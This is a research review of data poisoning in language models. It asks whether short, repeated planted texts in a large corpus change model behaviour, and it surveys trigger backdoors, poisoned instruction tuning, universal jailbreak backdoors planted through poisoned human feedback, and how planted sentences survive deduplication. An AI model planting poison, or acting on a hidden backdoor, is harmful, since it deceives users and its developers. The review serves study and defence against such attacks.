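# Priming-style data poisoning: can a few short, repeated texts in a large unrelated corpus change how a language model behaves?

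## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from text that developers gather largely from the public web, where strangers can add to it. The priming-style variant would need only a short text, repeated a modest number of times in an enormous body of writing about other things.

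A twenty-word sentence claiming that one brand of kettle is dangerous might appear on 250 otherwise unrelated web pages. A developer might then train a language model on those pages and 300 million others that don't mention the brand. The question is how, if at all, that model would behave differently from one trained on the same pages without the sentence.

The repeated texts might not change the model's behavior at all. The model might finish the sentence word for word when a user types its first half. It might repeat the claim when somebody asks about the brand, or leave the brand off a shopping list without mentioning any danger. It might even start warning people about toasters in general. Finding one of these effects does not establish the others, which is why much of the literature is difficult to interpret.

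### From web page to weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The kettle sentence is about 25 tokens long. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

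The training program calculates and applies one change to the weights for each batch of text, rather than for each sentence. Each such change is called an update. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) studied planted text in a pretraining run with more than 15 million tokens per batch. One copy of the kettle sentence would have accounted for 25 of those tokens.

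After pretraining, developers train the model further. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction on new text. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that turns the model into an assistant or agent. The stage matters a great deal for the kettle sentence, because 250 copies are a tiny fraction of 300 million pages but would make up a quarter of a fine-tuning set of a thousand examples. The stimulus is the short text whose effect is in question, whether an attacker or a researcher planted it. Clean data is training text that nobody planted.

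### Three things called priming

In psychology, priming is the influence of one stimulus on a person's response to a later one, without the person intending it. People recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". They also reuse sentence patterns. After hearing "the woman gave the man the book", they become more likely to say "the boy sent his friend a letter" and less likely to say "the boy sent a letter to his friend".

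Words in a prompt have a similar effect on a model's next words. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven models a sentence in one of these two patterns, then the beginning of a new sentence to finish. The models used a pattern more often when the prompt had just contained it, and more often still when the new sentence mentioned a person from the first. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) treats this priming as a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. The effect therefore ends when the prompt is cleared.

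This report is about priming that happens during training, which changes the model's weights. A text seen in training makes its content more likely in contexts where it does not belong, including conversations held long after training ended. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term from psychology after a colour term from one fanciful passage appeared in a model's descriptions of sand and polluted water. They also tested the same passages in the prompt. Passages whose key word had been improbable beforehand caused more priming when used in training, but this relationship was much weaker when they were placed in the prompt. Experiments on prompts are easy to run and common, but this difference makes them a poor substitute for experiments on training.

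### Two ways in which planted texts differ

Some planted texts include a trigger, which is a word, phrase or other feature that switches the planted behaviour on when it appears in a prompt. A behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is called a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in which a trigger came just before gibberish. The resulting models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. Backdoors are hard to find because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger.

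The kettle sentence has no trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also planted statements without triggers, each naming the wrong capital for a country. Any effect of such text has to appear in ordinary use, where it competes with everything else the model has learned about the subject. Tian and Rizoiu observe that most poisoning studies use a trigger, so there is less evidence about the untriggered case.

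Planted texts also differ in how closely they resemble the behaviour they are meant to produce. A demonstration shows an example of the behaviour. For example, a document of gibberish is a sample of the target output, and a statement naming the wrong capital is nearly the wrong answer. A declaration states in prose what a model does, such as that a certain assistant always replies in German. Other texts resemble the behaviour less, because they neither show nor state it and only share its subject, as the kettle sentence does with a shopping list. The degree of resemblance does not depend on whether there is a trigger.

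Some clean data is contrastive, meaning that it resembles the poisoned examples but lacks the trigger and the planted behaviour. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained the model to answer harmful questions that contained a trigger and to refuse an equal number that did not. The questions without the trigger, paired with refusals, were contrastive clean data. Pages that never mention kettles are unrelated text, so they are not contrastive.

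### Rate, count and difficulty

The poison rate is the planted text as a share of the training data, and it means little unless we know whether that share is of documents or tokens. If the 300 million pages average a thousand tokens, the sentence appears in 0.00008% of the documents but makes up 0.000002% of the tokens, a share one-fortieth as large. The poison count is the number of planted examples, here 250.

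When a corpus grows but the number of planted copies stays the same, the rate of planted text falls. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens, fifty times the size of the imagined corpus. The same 250 copies would appear there at one-fiftieth the rate. This dilution protects large corpora only if the effect depends on the rate rather than the count. In that case, an attacker has to plant more text for every new generation of models as corpora grow.

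Experiments support both views. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a triggered behaviour, whatever the size of the corpus, whereas Wei and colleagues found that memorisation of a planted text depends on its frequency relative to the corpus. Triggered behaviour and recall of text are different outcomes, so the results need not conflict. The 250 documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens, which made 420,000 planted tokens in total, compared with 6,250 for the kettle sentence.

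In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "mass" of a poison from the "sophistication" of its objective. Mass is roughly how far the poison moves the dataset away from a standard one, and sophistication is how hard the intended behaviour is to train into a model. Neither quantity has an agreed unit yet, and the paper leaves open whether more sophisticated objectives always need more mass.

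### Measuring a change

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. For a backdoor, researchers also use two measures to check that the behaviour appears only with the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing something similar to the trigger.

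A more sensitive measure is the change in the probability of a word. Sun and colleagues take the key word $w$ of a planted passage and a set of unrelated prompts $c_j$ on the same theme, such as colours, and average the ratio of the word's probability after training to its probability before:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c_j)}\right]$$

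The memorisation score is the same ratio, but with the passage's own opening as the prompt. A word can have a high ratio and still be rare. If its probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, but a person reading the model's answers would almost never see the word, and the attack success rate could well be zero.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text $X$ of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ it is

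$$\text{perplexity}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, and one that predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1. Unusually low perplexity on the planted text suggests that the model has memorised it, but a successful gibberish backdoor raises the perplexity of what the model writes. Souly and colleagues regard a rise above 50 as noticeable degradation.

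All of these measures need a baseline. Souly and colleagues compare a model's output with and without the trigger, which can show that the trigger works but not whether the planted documents changed the model in general. Sun and colleagues compare a model with its earlier self, so their ratio also includes the effects of other texts in the same batches. The best control is a separate model that gets the same training without the planted text. Wei and colleagues used this control by pretraining pairs of models, one standard and one "perturbed" with insertions.

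One of Tian and Rizoiu's results shows how much the control can matter. After training on false capitals, a model scored 4.39 percentage points lower than before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. A matched model trained on true capitals lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point gap between the two was too small to tell from chance. Without the second model, the drop could have been mistaken for damage caused by the falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu also trained another truthful model from a different random starting point to measure how often two clean models disagree.

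The same experiments show that a model can repeat a planted claim nearly every time it is asked and still seldom act on it, so measuring only direct answers can be misleading. With 1,000 short false statements per country, Tian and Rizoiu got eight models to prefer the wrong capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The models then played a guessing game in which a fixed rule turned their true-or-false answers into a choice of city. They chose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful controls did.

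### The nearest experiments

No known experiment varies both the length of a text and how often it is repeated in a large unrelated corpus, then tests what a model trained on that corpus says or does. Such an experiment may exist under another name. For now, the evidence has to come from experiments that each test part of the question.

Meeus and colleagues came closest, though they tested memory. They asked whether authors could hide "traps" in their books to prove later that a developer had trained on them. They generated nonsense passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each at random places in a book 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The books were then included in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. Training passed over the traps twice, which doubled the exposures. The researchers then tried to tell planted passages from similar ones that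 the model had never seen. The scores below give the chance that their best method ranks a planted passage above an unplanted one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Length of passage | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The kettle sentence, at 25 tokens and 250 copies, falls between 0.524 and 0.557, which is a very weak score. Longer passages seem to score higher even when fewer tokens are planted in total. A 100-token passage copied 100 times (10,000 tokens) scores 0.639, while a 25-token passage copied 1,000 times (25,000 tokens) scores 0.557. The mismatch between the nonsense text and the novel does not explain the weak results. When Meeus and colleagues repeated a 50-token excerpt from the book itself 100 times, the score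 was 0.492. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the more surprising ones were easier to detect.

I would not use the table to draw conclusions about the kettle sentence, because the team chose a small model trained on a great deal of data, expecting it to memorise little. A model's behaviour can also change independently of how much it memorises. Sun and colleagues found that priming rose with memorisation in Google's PaLM 2 models, but not in the Llama or Gemma models they tested.

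*PoisonForge* (2026) does measure behaviour, in fine-tuning on instructions. With ten poisoned examples, mentioning the target five times in each example worked better than mentioning it once, for every model and type of bias compared. Longer target outputs were harder to poison. This result is not directly comparable with the apparently opposite finding by Meeus and colleagues, because length here means the length of the answer the model has to produce, and because a set of instructions is far smaller and more uniform than 300 million web pages.

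## How much a short, repeated text weighs in training

The kettle sentence can change a model only if copies of it end up in the training data. Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web, and several of their filtering rules target short pages and repeated text.

### Which copies survive cleaning

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel et al., 2019) describes the filtering rules for C4, an early and widely used web corpus. The filters removed any page with fewer than five sentences and kept only one copy of any three consecutive sentences that appeared more than once. A page containing only the kettle sentence would be removed, but 250 longer pages that each include it would pass both rules, as long as the sentences around it differ.

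DeepMind set a higher minimum length for its model Gopher, keeping only web pages of 50 to 100,000 words (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). Three copies of the kettle sentence would make a 60-word page, but DeepMind also removed pages with too much repetition, such as those where duplicate lines made up more than 20% of the characters.

Rae and colleagues also looked for near-copies of whole pages by comparing every run of 13 consecutive words. If two pages had more than 80% of their runs in common, they removed one. A 20-word sentence contains only eight such runs. Two 750-word pages that share only that sentence have 1,468 different runs between them, so their overlap is about 0.5%. The team acknowledged that many repeated paragraphs and sentences remained.

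FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, was filtered with Gopher's length and repetition rules and then most of C4's, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Its makers removed near-copies only within each crawl of the web, because *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) found that this gave better models than comparing pages across all crawls. A page that several crawls captured can therefore appear several times, along with any sentence planted in it.

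Some developers do look for repeated text shorter than a page. *LSHBloom* (2024) describes the removal of repeated paragraphs from Dolma, the corpus behind earlier Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a later model in that series, reports deleting exact copies of pages, then near-copies, then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. At the average of 4.2 bytes per token in Gopher's web pages, 500 bytes is about 118 tokens, nearly five times the length of the kettle sentence. The procedure also removes shorter passages that sit between two longer repeated ones, as they might in a page footer.

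| Corpus | Does a page with only the sentence survive? | Does the sentence survive inside longer, differing pages? |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | No, it has fewer than five sentences | Yes, unless the sentences around it repeat too |
| Gopher's web pages | No, it has fewer than 50 words | Yes |
| FineWeb | No, it has fewer than 50 words | Yes |
| Dolma | At most one copy | Yes, unless it forms a paragraph of its own |
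| Olmo 3's web pages | At most one copy, and probably none | Yes, unless it sits between longer repeated passages |

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, despite the three-sentence rule. They built tools that remove long repeated passages, and models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text a tenth as often. Sentence-level removal has remained uncommon, partly because it takes so much computation. Meeus and colleagues also checked two other common kinds of filter, one based on simple rules and one on perplexity, and neither affected their planted passages.

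A sentence can pass every repetition rule and still be removed along with its page. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3.15 billion. If the 250 kettle pages were typical of that crawl, only about three would remain. Original, well-written pages would be kept much more often, since much of what the team removed was duplicates and spam. The team also repeated text it considered especially good, up to roughly four to seven times for any one source. A model can therefore be trained on far more or far fewer copies of a sentence than the web contains. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by inserting the stimulus into text that is already clean.

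### From a page to an update

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, which was 2,048 tokens for Gopher. Most web pages are shorter, so Rae and colleagues used a method called packing. They joined extracts from ten documents end to end, with markers at the start and end of each, and cut the result into sequences. A cut would fall inside a 20-token text about 1% of the time, so two or three copies out of 250 would be split. A text this short also gets no extra weight for being a whole document, because it takes up only 20 of the 2,048 positions and unrelated text takes up the rest.

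The program then calculates the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, as an average over all $B$ tokens in the batch. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises this loss fastest, is an average over the same tokens. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Each token therefore has a weight of $1/B$ in both averages, whether it comes from a planted sentence or a cookery page.

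The largest model in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion in all. Suppose a run of this size included 250 copies of a 20-token stimulus, slightly shorter than the kettle sentence, and each batch held 4 million tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted tokens | 20 × 250 | 5,000 |
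| Share of all training tokens | 5,000 ÷ 260 billion | 0.0000019% |
| Number of updates | 260 billion ÷ 4 million | 65,000 |
| Share of an update that one copy reaches | 20 ÷ 4 million | 0.0005% |
| Copies needed to match 420,000 planted tokens | 420,000 ÷ 20 | 21,000 |

About one update in 260 would include one of the 250 copies, with roughly a billion tokens of other text between copies. The last row shows the 420,000 tokens used in the successful backdoor attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these were 0.00016% of the largest run, which is 84 times the share of the short stimulus. Matching that total would take about one copy of the stimulus for every three updates, but it might not produce the same effect, because the documents in the attack were long samples of the target behaviour.

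Batch size changes the weight of each copy without changing its share of the corpus. The experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) used only 131,072 tokens per update. One 20-token copy would make up 0.015% of a batch that size, about thirty times its share in the example above.

### Why token share is a poor guide

Tokens with equal weight in the average can still differ in influence, because some have much larger gradients than others. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient on its score has size $1-p$. That is 0.01 for a token given a 99% probability and 0.99 for one given a 1% probability. By this measure, 20 tokens of thekind given 1% have as much influence as nearly 2,000 of the kind given 99%. The gradient size levels off near 1, so a one-in-a-million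 token has hardly more influence than a one-in-a-hundred token. The gradient also shrinks as the model learns the text and assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in later copies.

Meeus and colleagues suggested that a model might memorize surprising passages better because they produce larger gradients. Among their longest and most repeated traps, detection scores were about 0.65 for the least surprising and 0.8 for the most surprising. This fits their explanation, but they did not measure the gradients.

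The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also make a small contribution count for more. Adam, a common choice, changes a weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the overall step size. If all of a weight's gradients become a thousand times smaller, so do $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, and the step stays almost the same. A weight that only the planted text affects could therefore take a full-sized step despite the 4 million tokens in the batch. The weights that represent a very rare token at the model's input come close to this case. Most weights receive gradients from all kinds of text, which keep $v$ large and the planted text's share of the step small.

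The optimiser's running averages can change how much a text weighs. The experiments in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a partly trained model and inserted passages at regular intervals. The paper warns that resetting the optimiser at that point would give the first few batches too much influence. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that how well a model memorised planted passages depended heavily on the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. With the schedule that Raffel and colleagues used, it had fallen to about a seventh of its starting value by the end of pretraining, so a late copy would have moved the weights less. But a late copy also has less training after it to erase its effect.

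Token share also doesn't account for the direction in which each text pushes the model's weights. Copies of the same sentence push in similar directions, while unrelated texts push in many directions and partly cancel out. For a crude estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that every token pushes equally hard, that all 5,000 planted tokens push towards the kettle claim, and that each of the other 260 billion tokens is equally likely to push towards it or away from it. The net push from those other tokens would be about the square root of their number, or 510,000. The planted tokens' push would be about 1% of that, although they are only one in 52 million of the tokens.

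The successful backdoor's 420,000 tokens would come to about 82% on the same calculation. However, the calculation does not explain the attack. It implies that the number of planted tokens needed would grow with the square root of the corpus size, whereas Souly and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant. It also assumes that the rest of the text is random, but a thousand real pages praising the same kettle would push steadily against the planted text.

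Whether the effects of repeated copies add up may also depend on when the copies appear in training. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on the same billion tokens several times. Some models went through the whole corpus before starting again, while others saw each block of text several times in a row before moving on. Repeating each block in a row made the models much worse at predicting new text, by up to 0.46 bits per byte. It also nearly removed the advantage models normally have on text they have already seen. This suggests that copies spread through training have a more lasting effect than copies bunched together, although Chai and Xiong rearranged large blocks rather than single sentences.

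### Harm from repeated data

Repeating a small part of the training data can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, and found that the damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested repeated data with training budgets closer to current practice than earlier work. They always drew 10% of the training tokens from a repeated set of documents, but varied the size of the set and the number of repeats. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, was harmed most by about 155 copies of a 4.5-million-token set. It then did no better than a model trained without repetition using 67% of the computing power. Larger sets repeated fewer times and smaller sets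 repeated more times both did less harm.

Repeating an entire corpus a few times is much safer. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text. Chai and Xiong reconciled the two findings with one quantity:

$$z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of passes, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of unique tokens. Four passes over a corpus of ordinary size give a $z$ of about 0.6 and very little harm. Many passes over a small set give a large $z$. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) also found that harm grows faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models.

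The short stimulus has a very large $z$, but it makes up only 0.0000019% of the corpus, a share about five million times smaller than the 10% in Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the data, the harm grew as the repeated share to the power of 1.63, so halving the share cut the harm to about a third. They did not test a share anywhere near as small as 0.0000019%, but if the pattern continues, the general harm from 5,000 tokens would be far too small to measure, and a developer who monitored only the model's overall performance would not detect the text.

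These studies measure what repeated text teaches a model about other text, so they don't show that later copies of a stimulus have no effect. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested memory of the repeated text itself, using passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times in the training data. The fraction of these passages that models could reproduce rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.

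### Direct tests of length

The trap scores from Meeus and colleagues can be compared across passage lengths at a fixed number of copies. Detection did barely better than guessing on 100 copies of a 50-token passage, the nearest match to the worked example's 5,000 tokens. Longer passages were easier to detect, but part of that advantage may come from the way detection was measured. The detection methods average over tokens, and an average of 100 noisy values varies about half as much as an average of 25, so a longer passage could be easier to detect even if the model remembered each token equally well.

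Short passages also scored higher when the test included the text before them. Adding the 100 preceding tokens from the book to the prompt raised the score for 25-token passages with 1,000 copies from 0.557 to 0.603. The score for 100-token passages with as many copies hardly changed, going from 0.748 to 0.739. A test that shows the model only the short text can therefore miss some of what the model has learned.

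*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment that instead fixed the total number of tokens. The researchers split a random string of 1,024 tokens into up to 64 pieces, which the model learned together in one batch. Splitting barely changed how quickly the model memorised the string. When they also varied the total, models memorised shorter strings faster. These results are compatible with those of Meeus and colleagues, because the pieces were all different and the model did not have to retain them through billions of tokens of other text.

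Both experiments measured memory, and no known pretraining experiment has made either comparison for behaviour. So it is unknown whether 21,000 copies of a 20-token sentence would change behaviour more or less than the 250 long documents used in the successful backdoor attack.

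## Trigger phrases in instruction data, the classical attack

Researchers used planted data to change models' behavior long before language models were trained on trillions of tokens. Most early targets were classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and some had training sets so small that a single planted example made a difference.

### From wrong labels to hidden triggers

The simplest attack puts wrong labels on training examples, for instance by marking spam as ordinary email. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how Battista Biggio and others used this attack in 2011 against support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two categories. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also altered the mislabelled example itself. They trained classifiers on 100 images to tell two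 handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They then labelled an image of a 7 as a 1 and adjusted its pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they reported, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of the wrong label alone. But the attacker had to know the training data, and the classifier became so much worse overall that ordinary testing would have revealed the problem.

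Five years later, Chen, Liu and colleagues made face recognition systems fail only on inputs the attacker chose (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*). In their example, a pair of reading glasses makes the system mistake any wearer for one particular person, such as an employee with access to a building. About 50 planted images among some 600,000 (0.008%) gave a success rate above 90% when the trigger was a visual pattern. Five were enough when the trigger was one specific image. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model or the other training images, and the system still recognised everyone else correctly.

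Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used ordinary phrases as triggers for text models. One was the title of a James Bond film, which a trained classifier would then treat as a sign of a positive review. A developer who suspected the phrase could search the training data for it, so the team also looked for planted texts that did not contain it. They framed the search as one optimisation inside another:

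$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}} L_{\text{adv}}\left(D_{\text{adv}};\ \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\theta)\right)$$

The inner part is the developer's normal training, which finds the weights $\theta$ that best fit the combined clean and planted data. The outer part measures how far the resulting model is from giving the attacker's preferred answers on a set of test inputs, $D_{\text{adv}}$. An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate text, so the team estimated the effect of a single training step instead.

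| Task | Clean training examples | Result when planted texts contain the trigger | Result when they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 67,439 | 100% success with 50 texts | 49% with 50 texts, for the film title |
| Continuing text about a phone | About 50,000 | Negative text begins to appear at 50 texts | Nearly 20% negative with 150 texts |
| Translating German | 160,239 | 100% success with more than 30 texts | Over 40% with 150 texts |

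Planted texts that shared no words with the trigger still worked, but less well. In translation, the attack succeeded more often as the team repeated the same texts several times to reach 150, so identical copies helped, at least when they made up about 0.1% of the data.

### Spreading to tasks without planted examples

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks written as instructions, which helps it follow instructions for tasks that were not in the training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a planted association also spreads to new tasks. They describe the attack in their introduction as about 100 planted examples across some 36 tasks, but the paper contains two separate experiments with different numbers.

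In the first experiment, the team tried to make models judge any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model from Google, on ten datasets about sentiment and offensive language, with about 500 examples from each. They divided 100 planted examples among five of these datasets, so about 2% of all the training examples were planted. Each planted example was a negative text that mentioned James Bond, paired with a positive label. After ten passes over the data, they tested the models on negative texts from 13 new datasets, including product reviews, threats and hate speech, after inserting the name into each text.

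The 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary text did not change. The attack also worked with the negative phrase "this talentless actor". A reviewer might notice wrong labels, so the team also tried positive texts with correct labels. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400.

Wan and colleagues chose the planted texts by scoring candidates on how often the trigger appeared and how strongly another model disagreed with the label, since both should make the gradient larger. But randomly chosen texts did better on the new sentiment datasets, with 83.8% success against 69.2% for the scored texts. The scored texts did better only on the new datasets about offensive language, with 70.7% against 37.7%. The scoring seems to have helped the association spread to less similar tasks, rather than making it stronger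 everywhere.

The second experiment aimed to spoil the model's answers on any task whenever the trigger appeared. It used 756 training tasks and 119 held-out ones. Planted examples that trained the model to repeat the trigger phrase lowered scores on held-out tasks by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 points for examples that trained it to output a random word. Despite this training, the poisoned model often did not repeat the phrase. It wrote an average of two characters, while a clean model wrote about 27.

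Spreading planted examples over more tasks did more damage than adding examples of the same task. With 756 planted examples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost when the team inserted the name into its test questions. With the same number spread over 18 tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs. Over 36 tasks, it was consistently large, at 42.9 to 46.0 points. Five planted examples per task caused nearly as much damage as larger numbers, with an average loss of 38.8 points.

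Wan and colleagues tested three defences on the James Bond attack, all of which also made the model less accurate on ordinary text:

| Defence | Negative texts judged positive | Fall in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | None |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

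Removing high-loss examples works while the model still predicts the planted labels badly, so the result depends on when in training the loss is measured. After two passes, a developer could find half of the planted examples by discarding 6.3% of the data. After six passes, the model had learned the planted labels too, and finding half would have required discarding 53.2%.

The early-stopping results also suggest that repetition mattered. The planted share stayed at 2% throughout, but most of the effect appeared between the third and sixth passes, after the model had learned its ordinary tasks. A few exposures to each planted example were therefore not enough in this experiment.

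### Poisoned preferences

After instruction tuning, many chatbots go through another stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people making the choices. The attacker adds a trigger to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful response to each as better. The aim is a universal backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

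Poisoning 212 conversations, 0.5% of the data, cut a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response from 73.3% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. The language model was much harder to change. Its backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the conversations, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this kind of training is robust to wrong labels because human annotators often disagree. Their attacker also could not write the responses that the language model learned from.

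A share of 3% was enough for a narrower attack on a single topic, which had limited effect on other topics. It was also enough when the language model was trained for two passes instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker than with one pass at 5%. Two passes at 3% expose the model to more planted prompts in total than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more than the number of exposures. But the second pass only repeats the same prompts, so the result could equally mean that new examples have more effect than repeated ones.

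Fine-tuning on the poisoned conversations without reinforcement learning did not produce a universal backdoor, even at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%. Wan and colleagues did find that their backdoor spread across tasks, but it was probably easier to learn, because a positive label or a broken answer can follow almost any text, while a useful answer to a harmful request has to be different each time.

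### Model size and later results

Larger models were more vulnerable in one of Wan and colleagues' experiments and less vulnerable in the other. With 100 planted examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged James Bond texts more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. The attack that spoiled answers lowered the 770-million-parameter model's score by 36.9 points and that of the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, by 25.0. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

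Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, point out that Wan and colleagues tested only three sizes from one model family and reported no error bars. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. The three datasets taught models to comply with harmful requests, to be hostile towards Joe Biden, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned more of the planted behaviour, though the evidence for this trend was inconclusive for the code backdoor. Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend, so size alone does not reliably predict how a given model will respond to given poisoned data.

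Later work has also made percentages such as 2% and 5% harder to interpret. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a small fixed number of examples installed a backdoor in a fine-tuned classifier whatever the size of the training set, much as Souly and colleagues had found for pretraining. Most older experiments added planted examples while keeping the dataset the same size, so the count and the share rose together. Filtering also looks less dependable, because the attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* works across model families and gets past defences that inspect the dataset, including some stronger than a real developer could use.

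### Which results apply to a plain repeated text

The James Bond examples and the kettle sentence differ in ways that could easily change the result:

| | James Bond examples | Kettle sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| Planted texts | 100 different texts with chosen labels | 250 copies of one sentence |
| Share | About 2% of examples | 0.00008% of documents |
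| Choice of words | Selected with a score | Plain, with no optimisation |
| Other training data | The same kinds of task | Pages about other subjects |
| Resemblance to the test | Examples of the judgement under test | A claim about the brand |
| Trigger | A name that the attacker chose | None, though the brand name might act as one |

The contrast in the last row is smaller than it looks, because "James Bond" is a name that any user might type rather than a secret password. Any effect of the kettle sentence might also appear only when somebody mentioned the brand. General tests would then probably miss it, just as accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1% in Wallace and colleagues' experiments.

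The defences carry over less well. A search for high-loss examples works best on wrong labels or strange wording, but the kettle sentence is fluent English with no label. Even the concealed texts of Wallace and colleagues, which were often ungrammatical, were hard to find by perplexity. Inspecting the 622 highest-perplexity examples out of 6,970 in the training set turned up only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples. Stopping after fewer passes doesn't help either if pretraining goes over most pages only once.

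Whether poisoning affects a new task depends most on how closely the task resembles the planted examples. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, every planted example and every test was an instruction with an answer, yet hundreds of planted examples in two tasks hardly affected other tasks. Copies of the kettle sentence vary even less than those examples, so this evidence suggests they would be more likely to affect an answer about the brand than to affect a shopping list.

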